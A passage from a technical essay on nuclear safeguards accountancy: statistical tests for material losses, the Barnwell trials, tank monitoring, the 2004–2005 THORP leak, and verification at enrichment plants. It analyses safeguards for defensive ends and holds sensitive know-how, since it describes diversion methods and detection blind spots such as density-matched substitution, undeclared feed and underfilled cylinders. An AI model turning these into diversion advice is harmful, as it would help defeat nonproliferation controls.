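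The timing condition matters in practice. Suppose a diverter spreads a loss over twelve months, and the loss is just large enough for a yearly balance to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If he starts halfway through the accounting year, two yearly balances each contain half the loss. Each has a 50% chance of detecting it, so together they have a 75% chance. The slides give the same 75% for CUMUF when the starting date is unknown, about 79% for Page's test, and 94% for a scan test, which looks for the most suspicious stretch of residuals.

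### Running two tests

In the 1980s B. Jones answered the objection by proposing to run two Page's tests side by side. One has a large allowance and a low threshold, so it reacts quickly to an abrupt loss, and the other has a small allowance and a high threshold, so it accumulates evidence of a slow loss.

The two tests have to share the permitted false alarms. A simpler pair of tests shows roughly how much sensitivity each loses. If inspectors in the 40-week example, with random errors and exact inventories, allot 2.5% to the weekly tests and 2.5% to the yearly total, the weekly tests detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about 78% of the time instead of 84%. The yearly test detects the spread loss about 9% of the time instead of 16%, and chance alarms from the weekly tests add about three percentage points to that 9%. Running both is sensible, but it does not remove the limit on detecting protracted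 losses. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* makes the general point that inspectors cannot maximize both sensitivity and timeliness, and recommends comparing tests numerically for particular loss patterns.

### Results from simulated plants

The workshop compared eight basic tests in this way, some in several versions. In the cases below, a diverter takes about 30 kg of plutonium over ten successive balances. The transfer errors are about five times as large in the right-hand columns as in the left-hand column.

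| Test | Small transfer errors, loss starts at balance 21 | Large transfer errors, loss starts at balance 21 | Large transfer errors, loss starts at balance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each MUF separately | 19% | 3% | 10% |
| CUMUF after each balance | 75% | 9% | 4% |
| Modified Page's test on MUFs | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Sum of residuals, one-sided | 100% | 93% | 10% |
| Sum of residuals, two-sided | 100% | 90% | 99% |

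The tests on residuals did far better than the others when the transfer errors were large, because the earlier balances had already shown most of the systematic error. The right-hand column shows that these tests depend on a change in the loss. When the loss began with the first balance, the one-sided version had no loss-free period for comparison and detected the loss only 10% of the time. The two-sided version detected it 99% of the time because the loss stopped after ten balances, which was also a change. Gupta states that this kind of test cannot detect a uniform loss that continues through every balance.

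More frequent balances also made some protracted losses harder to detect. When the 30 kg went missing over 40 days or more, closing the balance every ten days instead of daily raised the detection probability from about 25% to 78%. These simulations support Avenhaus and Jaech, although the simulations also started with 20 loss-free balances.

Gupta and colleagues later reported better results for the same kind of plant. They simulated a balance every ten working days, or 20 a year, with 450 kg of plutonium in the process, and applied a two-sided Page's test to the residuals. The test detected an abrupt loss of about 17 kg, or a loss of about 28 kg spread over 20 balances, with 95% probability. With a conventional yearly balance, the loss would have had to exceed 350 kg. Page's test detected an abrupt loss of 25 kg within three weeks more than 99% of the time.

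The figure of 28 kg is consistent with the limit on protracted losses because the simulation began with a full year of 20 loss-free balances. Comparing the second year's results with the first year's largely cancelled any systematic error present in both. The limit still applies if the second year is judged on its own.

The argument by Gupta and colleagues is weak where it treats loss-free periods as a normal starting point, on the grounds that the IAEA had reported no sign of diversion at any facility since 1977. If the yearly balance detects a small loss only 6% of the time, a year without an alarm is poor evidence that nothing went missing. A diverter could also start when the plant opens, before any reference period exists. Even a legitimate recalibration changes the bias, which makes the old balances a poor guide to the new ones.

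According to the paper, its numbers mainly indicate trends, and real plants would probably do worse. The paper also reports that Page's test loses sensitivity if a diverter removes material in one period and returns part of it in the next.

### The Barnwell runs

Engineers tried NRTA with real equipment at the Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes five week-long runs in 1980. The operator circulated natural uranium in place of plutonium through the plant's plutonium purification section, starting each run with 400 to 500 kg. Most of the instruments had been installed for process control, not accountancy.

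The operator deliberately removed uranium to see whether the system would raise an alarm. In one series of removals, staff took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg from a storage tank. The two largest removals set off alarms, and the system estimated them at 6.0 and 3.1 kg. The other three were too small to stand out from the measurement errors.

In the fourth run, the people doing the accounts did not know when the removals would happen. The cumulative balance around the extraction columns showed three upward trends, each of which raised an alarm. Two were caused by test removals lasting several hours. The third was caused by a real but innocent loss of uranium to a waste stream that nobody was measuring. In the fifth run, staff removed 21 kg over about 25 hours, and the system estimated the removal at 24 kg.

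The team also drained the columns after two of the runs and measured their contents. The estimates were off by 5 to 25% for individual columns and by about 10% for all four together.

The trials showed that NRTA could work with ordinary plant instruments, but their "protracted" removals lasted about a day at most. In a later run, about 6 kg of uranium flowed through the columns each hour. If the flow was similar in the fifth run, the removal of 21 kg in 25 hours took about 14% of the uranium passing through. By contrast, taking 8 kg of plutonium from 8,000 kg over a year would remove 0.1%.

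That later run shows how much the results depend on the assumed errors. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) analysed 95 hours of it from May 1981, divided into 19 five-hour balances around the four columns. The standard deviation for the whole period, calculated from planned flows and stated instrument errors, was 81 kg, while only about 570 kg of uranium passed through. A uniform loss would have had to reach about 320 kg for CUMUF to detect it with 95% probability.

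The actual data differed from the plan. Neighbouring balances had correlations of roughly −0.25 to −0.6, which meant that errors in estimating the column contents dominated. A fault also kept one column's reading at zero for 60 hours. CUMUF, GEMUF and Page's test raised no alarm, but a fourth test did, because more uranium appeared to leave the columns than enter them.

Beedgen suspected that his assumed error of 20% for the column contents was too low. When he raised it towards 60%, within the operator's range of 20 to 76%, the alarm disappeared. This change was reasonable for an apparent gain, but an inspector who revises the error estimates after every alarm could also explain away a real loss. The operator and inspectors therefore need to agree on the error model before they see the results.

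### Monitoring the tanks between balances

A plant collects far more data than a weekly balance needs, because the dip tubes in its tanks give readings every few seconds or minutes. Software can divide each tank's record into waiting periods, when the amount should stay constant, and transfers, when the amount leaving one tank should match the amount arriving in the next. This is called solution monitoring. It is the best-known form of process monitoring, which also uses temperatures, flow rates, acid concentrations and camera images.

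Waiting periods are especially useful because the same instrument measures the same tank at the beginning and the end, so most of its systematic error cancels. In 2012 slides, Burr and colleagues reported simulations of seven tanks with a false-alarm rate of 5% per 30 days. They counted a loss of about 1% of the plant's throughput in 30 days as moderate, and about 3% as large.

| Data tested | Moderate loss from one tank | Large loss from one tank | Very large loss spread over all tanks |
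| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material balances only | 17% | 50% | 95% |
| Waiting periods in the affected tank only | 50% | 99% | 5% |
| All data combined | 21% | 85% | 32% |

Monitoring the right tank works very well, but inspectors don't know in advance which tank that is. Combining all the data gives reasonable protection against a large loss from a single tank, but it cuts detection of a very widespread loss from 95% to 32%. The slides suggest that a good design can keep this reduction small, but these results don't support that.

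In their 2015 paper, Burr and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict with a two-part test for 13 vessels and the overall balance. They ran a separate Page's test on each of the 14 data series within each balance period, and carried information from one period to the next so that evidence of a slow loss could accumulate. The highest of the 14 scores was better for detecting a loss from one place, while their average was better for detecting a widespread loss. Burr and colleagues concede that when the loss is equal in every period, adding up the material balances detects it better than a test that examines each transfer.

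The simulations of the seven tanks included measurement errors but left out ordinary process variation, which is considerable in a working plant. Solution evaporates or condenses, and its volume changes with temperature. Pumps and pipes retain some liquid from one batch and release it into a later one. The resulting differences often form several clusters instead of one bell curve, so thresholds based on a normal distribution can cause too many false alarms.

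Suppose a plant checks 13 vessels once a day for 200 days, for a total of 2,600 tests. To keep the probability of a false alarm during the year at 5%, the threshold for normally distributed errors has to be about 4.1 standard deviations. If liquid left in a pipe adds an apparent loss of four standard deviations in one test out of 20, the plant would have about 59 false alarms a year. Getting back to 5% would require a threshold of about 7.4, and the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability in an ordinary transfer would rise from 5.8 to 9.0 standard deviations. Plants can reduce the problem by learning each tank's normal behaviour, but a diversion during the learning period would then count as normal.

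Process monitoring offers one way around the limit on detecting protracted losses. Some streams, such as the waste hulls, should contain very little plutonium. If a model can predict that amount from the acid concentration, temperature and dissolving time, even a modest steady diversion through the hulls would noticeably exceed the prediction. This works only if the model is accurate and the diverter uses that route.

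Diversion can also go unnoticed because most tank instruments measure volume and density, from which analysts infer the plutonium concentration. Burr and colleagues describe how someone could remove plutonium solution from a waiting tank and replace it with other liquid of the same density. The tank's volume and density readings would show no loss at any point. If the diverter did this within a day, at a plant processing about 50 kg of plutonium a day, the concentrations downstream could return to normal before the next monthly measurement.

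## The THORP leak of 2004–2005: an unplanned test

Most evidence on near-real-time accountancy comes from simulations and short trials with losses chosen in advance. A leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, was an unplanned test of a working plant's accounts. Over eight or nine months in 2004 and 2005, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel escaped from a broken pipe and collected on the floor of a sealed cell.

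Lyman's paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center puts the leak at 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, put it at 22 tonnes and about 160 kg, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. The plutonium loss was therefore 20 to 24 significant quantities, and the two estimates differ by almost four.

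Nobody was hiding this loss, and the plant's accounts were well regarded. In 2001 officials from BNFL, which then ran the plant, and Euratom, the European safeguards inspectorate, wrote in a joint paper that near-real-time accountancy at THORP was "fully operational". In February 2005, after the pipe had broken, BNFL called the plant's systems for estimating its plutonium the most advanced in the world.

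### The broken pipe

In Head End, the first section of THORP's process, the dissolved fuel passes through centrifuges and flows into one of two accountancy tanks of about 23 cubic metres each. Staff stir, sample and weigh it there. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006) explain in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* that weighing the whole tank proved necessary for an accurate measurement. Each tank therefore hangs on rods from load cells outside the radiation shielding.

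A hanging tank sways when jets of liquid stir its contents. Late in the design process, engineers removed the blocks that restrained the tanks, because the blocks might have overloaded the cell walls in an earthquake. They calculated that the tanks would barely move if staff stirred them only when full, for three hours at a time, but the operating instructions did not stress these limits. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this would improve the plutonium and uranium measurements. This stirring helped to break the pipe that fed one of the tanks.

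According to the US Department of Energy, the pipe may have started leaking in July 2004, and investigators believe a major break occurred on about 15 January 2005. The pipe broke just above the tank. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG Thorp* (2006), a review by the consulting engineer John Large, notes that the broken ends stayed roughly in line. Liquid kept running into the tank, while some splashed out and ran down the side.

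### Nine months of evidence

The operator, by then called British Nuclear Group, held a board of inquiry. Nuclear Engineering International based a detailed chronology on the board's report. THORP processed fuel in campaigns, and the leak affected campaigns A (14 July to 3 August 2004), B (9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005) and C (31 January to 25 February 2005). For each campaign, staff calculated the shipper/receiver difference, here the gap between the fuel's contents in reactor records and the amount measured in the accountancy tanks. This difference normally stayed within ±0.45%.

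| Date | Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for campaign A | None; the excess seemed insignificant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 g of uranium per litre in the sump under the tanks | The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it until the leak came to light |
| November 2004 | 9 g per litre in a neighbouring sump | None on record |
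| 15 January 2005 | Sump level up 8 cm, cell 3°C warmer | None; operators did not normally watch the cell temperature |
| February 2005 | 61 g per litre in the neighbouring sump | None on record |
| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for campaign B | An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Differences of 3.9% and 9% | Request for a camera inspection |
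| 20 April 2005 | Camera shows liquid on the cell floor | The plant had already stopped |

The sumps should have contained no uranium, and the board judged that only a significant leak could credibly explain such readings. The level gauge in the sump under the tanks was also faulty. It had signalled a low level more than 100 times in eight months, and had then stuck at a normal reading. When staff reset it remotely, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Many attempts to sample that sump produced an empty container, and staff seldom tried again. The plant's safety case assumed that operators would detect and recover any such leak within a few days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*.

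The board thought in hindsight that the 0.59% in the accounts for campaign A could have been an early sign. Whether it was large enough to trigger an alarm depends on what the normal margin of 0.45% represents. If the margin is two standard deviations, 0.59% is about 2.6 standard deviations, enough for an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the margin is one standard deviation, 0.59% is only 1.3 standard deviations and would not trigger an alarm.

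Even the clear results came late. The 3% figure for campaign B came 47 days after the campaign ended. It was almost seven times the normal margin, enough to raise an alarm under any reasonable statistical test, but staff spent another month deciding whether to believe it. Provisional figures for campaign C showed no significant loss, suggesting that the problem was confined to campaign B, but the final figure, 48 days after campaign C ended, was 9%. Operations managers heard of the accountants' concern only after three high results in a row. They then postponed the camera inspection from the weekend to the following week, although it was supposed to take priority over production.

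Large's review for Greenpeace International and the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International disagree about what the April figures measured. The review treats 3.9% and 9% as successive corrections to the 3% for campaign B, while the journal assigns 3.9% to campaign A and 9% to campaign C. The journal's reading fits the amounts better. At 3 tonnes of uranium a day, the low end of THORP's usual range, 9% of campaign B would be about 39 tonnes, nearly twice the whole leak. The journal's figures, with 3% for B, add up to about 22 tonnes, which is the regulator's total. They would also mean that about 2.5 tonnes, containing two or three significant quantities of plutonium, had leaked by early August 2004. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the leak stayed small until January.

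The control system also logged how much liquid left the tank after the centrifuges and how much arrived in the accountancy tank, and the gap between the two kept growing. Solution monitoring makes this comparison, but operators did not routinely look at these records. Burrows and colleagues argue that the gap would have become noticeable only shortly before the accounts revealed the leak.

That may be too generous to the operators, because the large leak began two months before the first clear accounting result. If they filled the two tanks in turn and only one leaked, an average loss of 9% means that about 18% of the liquid sent to the damaged tank, or roughly 4 cubic metres in every 23, never reached it. The operators could have compared that tank with the intact one.

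### A loss ahead of the first measurement

THORP had separate material balance areas for fuel storage, Head End, chemical separation and production of the two oxides. The leak was in Head End, just before the accountancy tank, where staff first measured the dissolved fuel. All the later accounts started from that measurement.

Suppose reactor records put 100 kg of plutonium in a batch of fuel, and 9 kg spills beside the tank. The tank measurement gives 91 kg, which the plant enters as the receipt for chemical separation. If 91 kg then comes out as product and waste, the MUF for chemical separation is zero, and it would still be zero if the plant closed that balance every day instead of every year. The 9 kg appears only in the comparison between the tank measurement and the reactor records, as did Tokai's shortfall of 206 kg.

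It is unclear whether THORP's near-real-time balances covered Head End. If they did, the figures for plutonium received there would have had to come from reactor calculations, because nobody had yet measured it. The loss should still have been noticeable in early 2005. At 3 tonnes of uranium a day, a 9% loss in campaign C amounts to about 7 tonnes of uranium and 50 to 70 kg of plutonium in less than four weeks, or roughly two significant quantities a week. But faster results would have helped only if they were reliable, and the provisional figures for this campaign had shown nothing wrong.

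If the frequent balances did not cover Head End, the plant relied on a slower check there. According to Burrows and colleagues, staff took a physical inventory at least every six months, and typically after each customer's campaign. This slower accounting revealed the leak.

### Lyman and the operator's review

The operator's review commended the safeguards department for detecting the leak. It also said that the accountancy system provided overall balances and was not designed to "track material on a more real time basis". It recommended a new tracking system to detect leaks and misdirected material promptly.

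Lyman found this baffling given the claims made in 2001, and concluded that they had been a bluff. He credited the accounts with providing the first recognised warning while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. But he thought the leak cast doubt on whether near-real-time accountancy could do what its supporters promised.

The two statements can both be true if the frequent balances started at the accountancy tank. The recommendation for a new tracking system fits this explanation, since it would have made little sense if a working system already followed material through Head End. In that case, the leak shows that "fully operational" was a misleading description of a plant where 20 significant quantities could escape upstream of the frequent balances, but it is not evidence that such balances fail where operators use them. If the frequent balances did cover Head End, Lyman's harsher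 verdict is justified, because they missed a loss many times larger than the normal margin.

Lyman also criticised Euratom, which had access to the operator's accounts and, apparently, to process data on which it ran its own statistical tests. Inspectors were continuously present at THORP and had their own instruments. Lyman saw no indication that they had noticed the loss before the operator did. He did not rule this out, but no source reports that they raised the alarm.

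### From a leak to a diversion

The leaked solution left evidence that stolen solution would not have left. It raised the sump level, warmed the cell and put uranium into the samples, and staff eventually found it with a camera. They pumped it back into tanks, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that all of it stayed inside the cell. If somebody had piped it out of the building, inspectors would have had to rely on the shipper/receiver difference, the transfer records and whatever surveillance covered the route.

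The plutonium would also have been much harder to steal than to lose through a leak. Each significant quantity was dissolved in about 3,500 to 4,200 litres of acid, much as in Rokkasho's dissolver, and a thief would still have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. The leak therefore provides little evidence about THORP's later stages, where the plutonium was already separated.

Finding 190 kg also does not show that the accounts could have found 8 kg, the significant quantity for plutonium. At 3 tonnes a day, campaign B processed about 430 tonnes of uranium, for which the normal margin of 0.45% corresponds to 14 to 19 kg of plutonium. A diverter could have taken a significant quantity during the campaign without pushing the difference outside the margin.

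Lyman held Euratom to the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium, but the three-month goal for plutonium in spent fuel seems fairer because the solution still contained the fission products. The accounts showed an anomaly two months after the major break on 15 January, and staff found the liquid after 95 days, just over the three-month limit. If the count starts in the summer of 2004, the plant missed both goals by months, although nobody knows exactly when the first 8 kg had escaped.

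An operator who is diverting material would also falsify the records, for example by adjusting the tank readings or by understating the plutonium in the incoming fuel so that the difference stayed small. THORP's operator did neither, so the case shows how honest staff treated a true alarm, not whether inspectors can expose false data. Bellona (2007), an environmental group, quotes the HSE's finding of "an absence of a questioning attitude", even where accountancy data indicated a problem. Every employee the board interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error, even though a pipe in another cell had leaked for years before anyone noticed it in 1998.

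The detection probabilities in a safeguards plan measure how often a diversion would raise an alarm, but not how often staff would act on it. If a test raises an alarm for 95% of diversions but staff explain away half of those alarms, only about 48% of diversions lead to a timely investigation. THORP staff who considered a leak inconceivable would probably have found theft by their colleagues even harder to believe.

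British Nuclear Group pleaded guilty to breaching its licence conditions and paid a £500,000 fine. The regulator allowed THORP to restart in January 2007, 20 months after the leak was discovered. The repair also posed an accounting problem. In early 2006 the plant's new owner, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, preferred to abandon the damaged tank and measure the solution in the other one by volume instead of weight. Large warned that Euratom might need time to agree, since the switch would change the measurement on which all of THORP's later accounts depended.

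## Enrichment plants that never stop

At THORP, solution leaked out before the first reliable measurement, so the later accounts never included it. The operator of a uranium enrichment plant could create the same gap on purpose by feeding unrecorded uranium into the machines.

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%. A gas centrifuge plant raises the percentage by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine raises the percentage only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. Enriched product leaves at one end and depleted uranium, known as tails, at the other.

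Inspectors mostly see the steel cylinders in which uranium arrives and leaves. They cannot sample the gas in the cascades item by item, and the centrifuges run for years without stopping. This does little harm to the accounts because the centrifuges hold little uranium. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) describe a reference plant with 80 cascades. They assume 1,000 centrifuges in each cascade and 20 g of uranium per centrifuge, including what is in the pipes, which gives 1.6 tonnes for the whole plant. Even if all of it were enriched to 5%, it would contain only 80 kg of uranium-235, and most of it is far less enriched. The amount also changes little from one inventory to the next, so it largely cancels out of the balance.

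### The yearly balance

Separative work measures the effort needed to split uranium into an enriched and a depleted part, and a plant's capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU) a year. The reference plant has a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors.

If the product contains 4.5% uranium-235 and the tails 0.25%, each million SWU takes in about 1,340 tonnes of natural uranium, with 9.5 tonnes of uranium-235. About 6.5 tonnes of that leaves in the product and 3 tonnes in the tails. The IAEA's expected uncertainty of 0.2% for enrichment plants then comes to 19 kg. The chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, here 75 kg of uranium-235, is

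Φ(75/19 − 1.645) ≈ 99%.

At 5 million SWU the uncertainty grows to 95 kg, and the detection probability falls to about 20%.

The result also depends on how the operator runs the plant. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues assumed 5% product and 0.34% tails in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (2010). An operator who leaves more uranium-235 in the tails needs more feed for the same separative work, which raises sigma-MUF, in this case to 26 kg per million SWU.

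| Capacity (million SWU a year) | Sigma-MUF, 4.5% product and 0.25% tails | Chance of detecting a 75 kg loss | Sigma-MUF, 5% product and 0.34% tails | Chance of detecting a 75 kg loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 kg | over 99% | 13 kg | over 99% |
| 1 | 19 kg | 99% | 26 kg | 89% |
| 3 | 57 kg | 37% | 79 kg | 24% |
| 5 | 95 kg | 20% | 131 kg | 14% |
| 9 | 172 kg | 11% | 236 kg | 9% |

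With the lower tails, the balance gives a 95% chance of detection only up to about 1.2 million SWU. Modern plants are larger. A companion paper, *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010), puts 3 million SWU at the lower end of the large plants then being built or expanded, and models existing or planned plants of up to 9 million. The IAEA's goal for low enriched uranium is lower, a 50% chance of detection within a year, which the balance can meet up to about 2.4 million SWU.

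Inspectors also check the cylinders that make up the material balance. The 3 million SWU plant in the 2010 papers handles 690 feed, 318 product and 636 tails cylinders a year. A full product cylinder holds about 69 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter needs just over one for a significant quantity. Under the usual sample-size formula, inspectors would then need 429 measurements a year, 119 of them laboratory analyses, for a 50% chance of detecting the diversion. For a 95% chance, they would have to measure 1,185 of the 1,644 cylinders.

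### Uranium outside the accounts

An operator could bring in undeclared natural uranium, enrich it, and remove both the product and the tails. None of this uranium enters the material balance, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) does not change. Better scales and laboratories would not detect it, because the contents of every declared cylinder match its label.

The quantities involved are small compared with what a plant normally handles. With product enriched to 5% and tails at 0.34%, producing 75 kg of uranium-235 in product takes about 19 tonnes of natural uranium. That fills a little over two feed cylinders, and the output fills about one product cylinder and two tails cylinders.

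An operator could also misuse the machines to make high enriched uranium and replace any declared material he used, so that the records still match the cylinders. This is the greater worry, because high enriched uranium can go directly into a weapon, while low enriched uranium needs further enrichment, perhaps at a secret plant. Lyman argued in his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center that accounting for low enriched uranium still matters, since even the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the agency could not be sure of finding every secret plant.

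The inspection system was slow to cover undeclared feed. In November 1980 the IAEA, which had no experience of safeguarding enrichment plants, joined Euratom, the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries behind the enrichment company URENCO in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The project agreed on an approach in March 1983. It covered theft of declared uranium and production of high enriched uranium, but not undeclared feed. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) report in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that the IAEA began to address undeclared feed seriously only in April 2005. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* summarises the IAEA's model approach of June 2006, which made undeclared production one of three things that inspectors must detect in time.

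### Unannounced access and swipe samples

Under the 1983 approach, operators let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. For plants of up to about 1 million SWU, the project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year. Inspectors compare the pipework with photographs of the arrangement they verified earlier, because operators would normally have to change it to make high enriched uranium.

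The timing of these visits gives a calculable probability. If a misuse leaves visible traces for T days, and inspectors make r visits on random days of the year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those days is

1 − (1 − T/365)^r.

Twelve visits would catch a misuse lasting 25 days about 57% of the time, and one lasting five days about 15% of the time. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise altered pipework whenever they see it. Large plants can produce a significant quantity faster than small ones. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that unannounced inspections work against the production of high enriched uranium only if making a significant quantity takes 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants.

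Swipe samples can reveal misuse after it has ended. Small amounts of gas escape when staff connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles that settle on surfaces. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of the particles. Particles enriched to 60% would be hard to explain in a plant licensed for 5%. The IAEA began taking swipe samples in the 1990s, both inside and outside the halls.

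Swipe sampling does not yield a detection probability as a sample of cylinders does, because nobody knows how many telltale particles a given misuse would release or how likely a cloth is to pick one up. Laboratory analysis also takes time, and the IAEA's deadline for high enriched uranium is one month. Swipes give little protection against undeclared feed, because extra uranium enriched to the declared 5% leaves the same kind of particles as the declared product.

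### Monitors on the pipes

An online enrichment monitor measures the gas while the plant runs. A detector on the outside of a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of gas in the pipe. Dividing the uranium-235 measurement by the total amount of gas gives the enrichment. Uranium deposits on the pipe wall also emit gamma rays, so the monitor has to subtract their contribution.

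The reference plant would need 24 monitors, one on each of the feed, product and tails pipes of its eight groups of cascades. Goldston and colleagues suggest that each monitor could send a two-bit signal every six hours, showing whether it works and whether a person needs to check something. They also insist on an extremely low false-alarm rate. The rate has to be low because the monitors would send about 35,000 signals a year in total. If errors are independent and normally distributed, keeping the chance of even one false alarm in a year to 5% requires setting each alarm threshold at about 4.7 standard deviations.

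A threshold of 4.7 standard deviations would still be sensitive enough. In a trial by Los Alamos and URENCO, reported in *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, the error was normally below 1% of the measured value. With a 1% error, a monitor on a 5% product pipe would detect a rise to about 5.3% with 95% probability, and high enriched uranium would be unmistakable. But the trial also recorded some jumps in the passive measurement, which the threshold does not allow for.

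The calculation covers only gas that passes the detector. It also doesn't account for quantity, since 5% product gives the same reading whether or not the feed was declared. To check quantities, inspectors can continuously record the weight of every cylinder as it empties into the plant or fills. *Results of Continuous Load Cell Monitoring Field Trial for UF6 Withdrawals* describes six months of such recording on two cylinder scales at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio in 2009. Software picked out the events that mattered for verification. Combining enrichment readings with weights would allow a nearly continuous material balance for each group of cascades.

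The weak point is that the operator controls some of the instruments. The operator owns the scales, so Goldston and colleagues warn that the weights are not an independent measurement. They would add flow meters under IAEA seal, but Boyer and colleagues had called an unobtrusive flow meter "an elusive technical goal for years". The enrichment reading may also depend on the operator. According to *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, the enrichment monitor's design assumed a pressure signal shared with the operator, and the IAEA wanted an independent one. Goldston and colleagues, by contrast, describe pressure sensors inside the IAEA's sealed enclosure.

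Monitors also have little to measure when part of a plant is shut for maintenance. For those periods, Goldston and colleagues propose cameras whose software reports changes in the pipework without releasing the images, and lasers that detect the hydrogen fluoride that escapes when somebody opens a pipe. An alarm would prompt an unannounced visit.

The IAEA first used an online monitor in 2016, at Iran's Natanz plant. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that prototypes were still undergoing tests in centrifuge plants. The successor, also still a prototype ten years later, weighs less than 14 kg, about half as much as the first model, and measures the gas and the wall deposits separately. In January, Nuclear News reported in *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) that the monitor would be tested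 at an IAEA centre in Britain and then in field trials. PNNL (2026), however, wrote that its team had visited the centre for a test the previous August. In both accounts, the new monitor had not yet reached a working enrichment plant.

### Weighing and scanning every cylinder

Inspectors with hand-held detectors can measure only some of the cylinders, and each reading covers less than 1% of the uranium inside. An unattended cylinder station would measure all of them. The operator places each cylinder on a platform with scales, radiation detectors and cameras, and the station sends the data to the inspectors.

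*Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports an eight-month test of a prototype, starting in April 2015, at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. It compares two detectors, one using gamma rays and neutrons and the other using neutrons alone. The table gives each detector's error for 229 ordinary cylinder scans, measured as the standard deviation of the differences from the operator's declared values. The lower figures are for cylinders filled at a single enrichment plant, either Eunice in New Mexico or Capenhurst in England.

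| Measurement | Gamma and neutron detector | Neutron detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment, all cylinders | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Enrichment, cylinders from one plant | 3.5% | 1.9–3.4% |
| Mass of uranium-235, all cylinders | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Mass of uranium-235, cylinders from one plant | 2.6–3.0% | 2.1–2.9% |

The errors are smaller for a single plant because most of the neutrons come indirectly from uranium-234, and the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 is fairly stable within one plant but differs between plants. An enrichment plant mostly scans its own product, so the single-plant figures are the better guide, and they meet the IAEA's target of 3% for the mass of uranium-235.

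From these errors and computer models, the team estimated how much of a cylinder's contents somebody could replace with depleted uranium before the station detected it. With at least a 90% chance of detection and a false alarm rate below 1%, the limit was about 8% for the neutron detector and 13% for the other. Comparing two scans of the same cylinder is far more sensitive because most of the error is the same in both, and the neutron detector could then detect a change of less than 0.5%. But this comparison reveals only what has changed since the first scan, so it would miss a cylinder that the operator had underfilled from the start.

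Cylinder stations therefore restore a calculable detection probability, but only for declared cylinders. Boyer and colleagues credit unattended systems with 100% detection because they monitor all the material passing through the plant, and would cut the laboratory samples at a plant of 3 million SWU from 119 a year to as few as five. This seems too generous. An 8% shortfall in a product cylinder is about 5.5 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter could collect 75 kg from 14 cylinders, or take smaller amounts, which the station would probably miss, from more cylinders. Adding up the readings wouldn't reliably expose the diversion either, because a 1% error shared by all the product scans would amount to 221 kg a year, nearly three significant quantities. Laboratory samples are still useful because their error for product is about 0.1%, which the station cannot match.

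A station must also keep working. In the South Carolina trial, the scales and some of the communications equipment failed for part of the time, and a software fault spoiled one detector's data for 14 cylinders. The radiation detectors did not fail. Boyer and colleagues calculate that at a plant of 3 million SWU that sends its data weekly, one complete failure would leave 34 cylinders unmeasured, including seven product cylinders containing a total of about 490 kg of uranium-235.

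*Gamma-Ray Enrichment Analysis of Field-Trial Data from an Unattended Cylinder Verification Station* (McDonald, Zalavadia and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second trial, in 2019, with 268 cylinders, also at a fuel factory. Neither trial could show whether a station would detect undeclared uranium at an enrichment plant, where an operator would have every reason to move the undeclared cylinders around the station.

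### Declarations in advance, inspections at random

The remaining method was designed partly to find those extra cylinders. Every day, before he knows whether there will be an inspection, the operator enters the state of his plant in a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer that inspectors can read later. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random days and compare the plant with that day's entry. Gordon and Sanborn, of Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed this in 1984 for a planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth.

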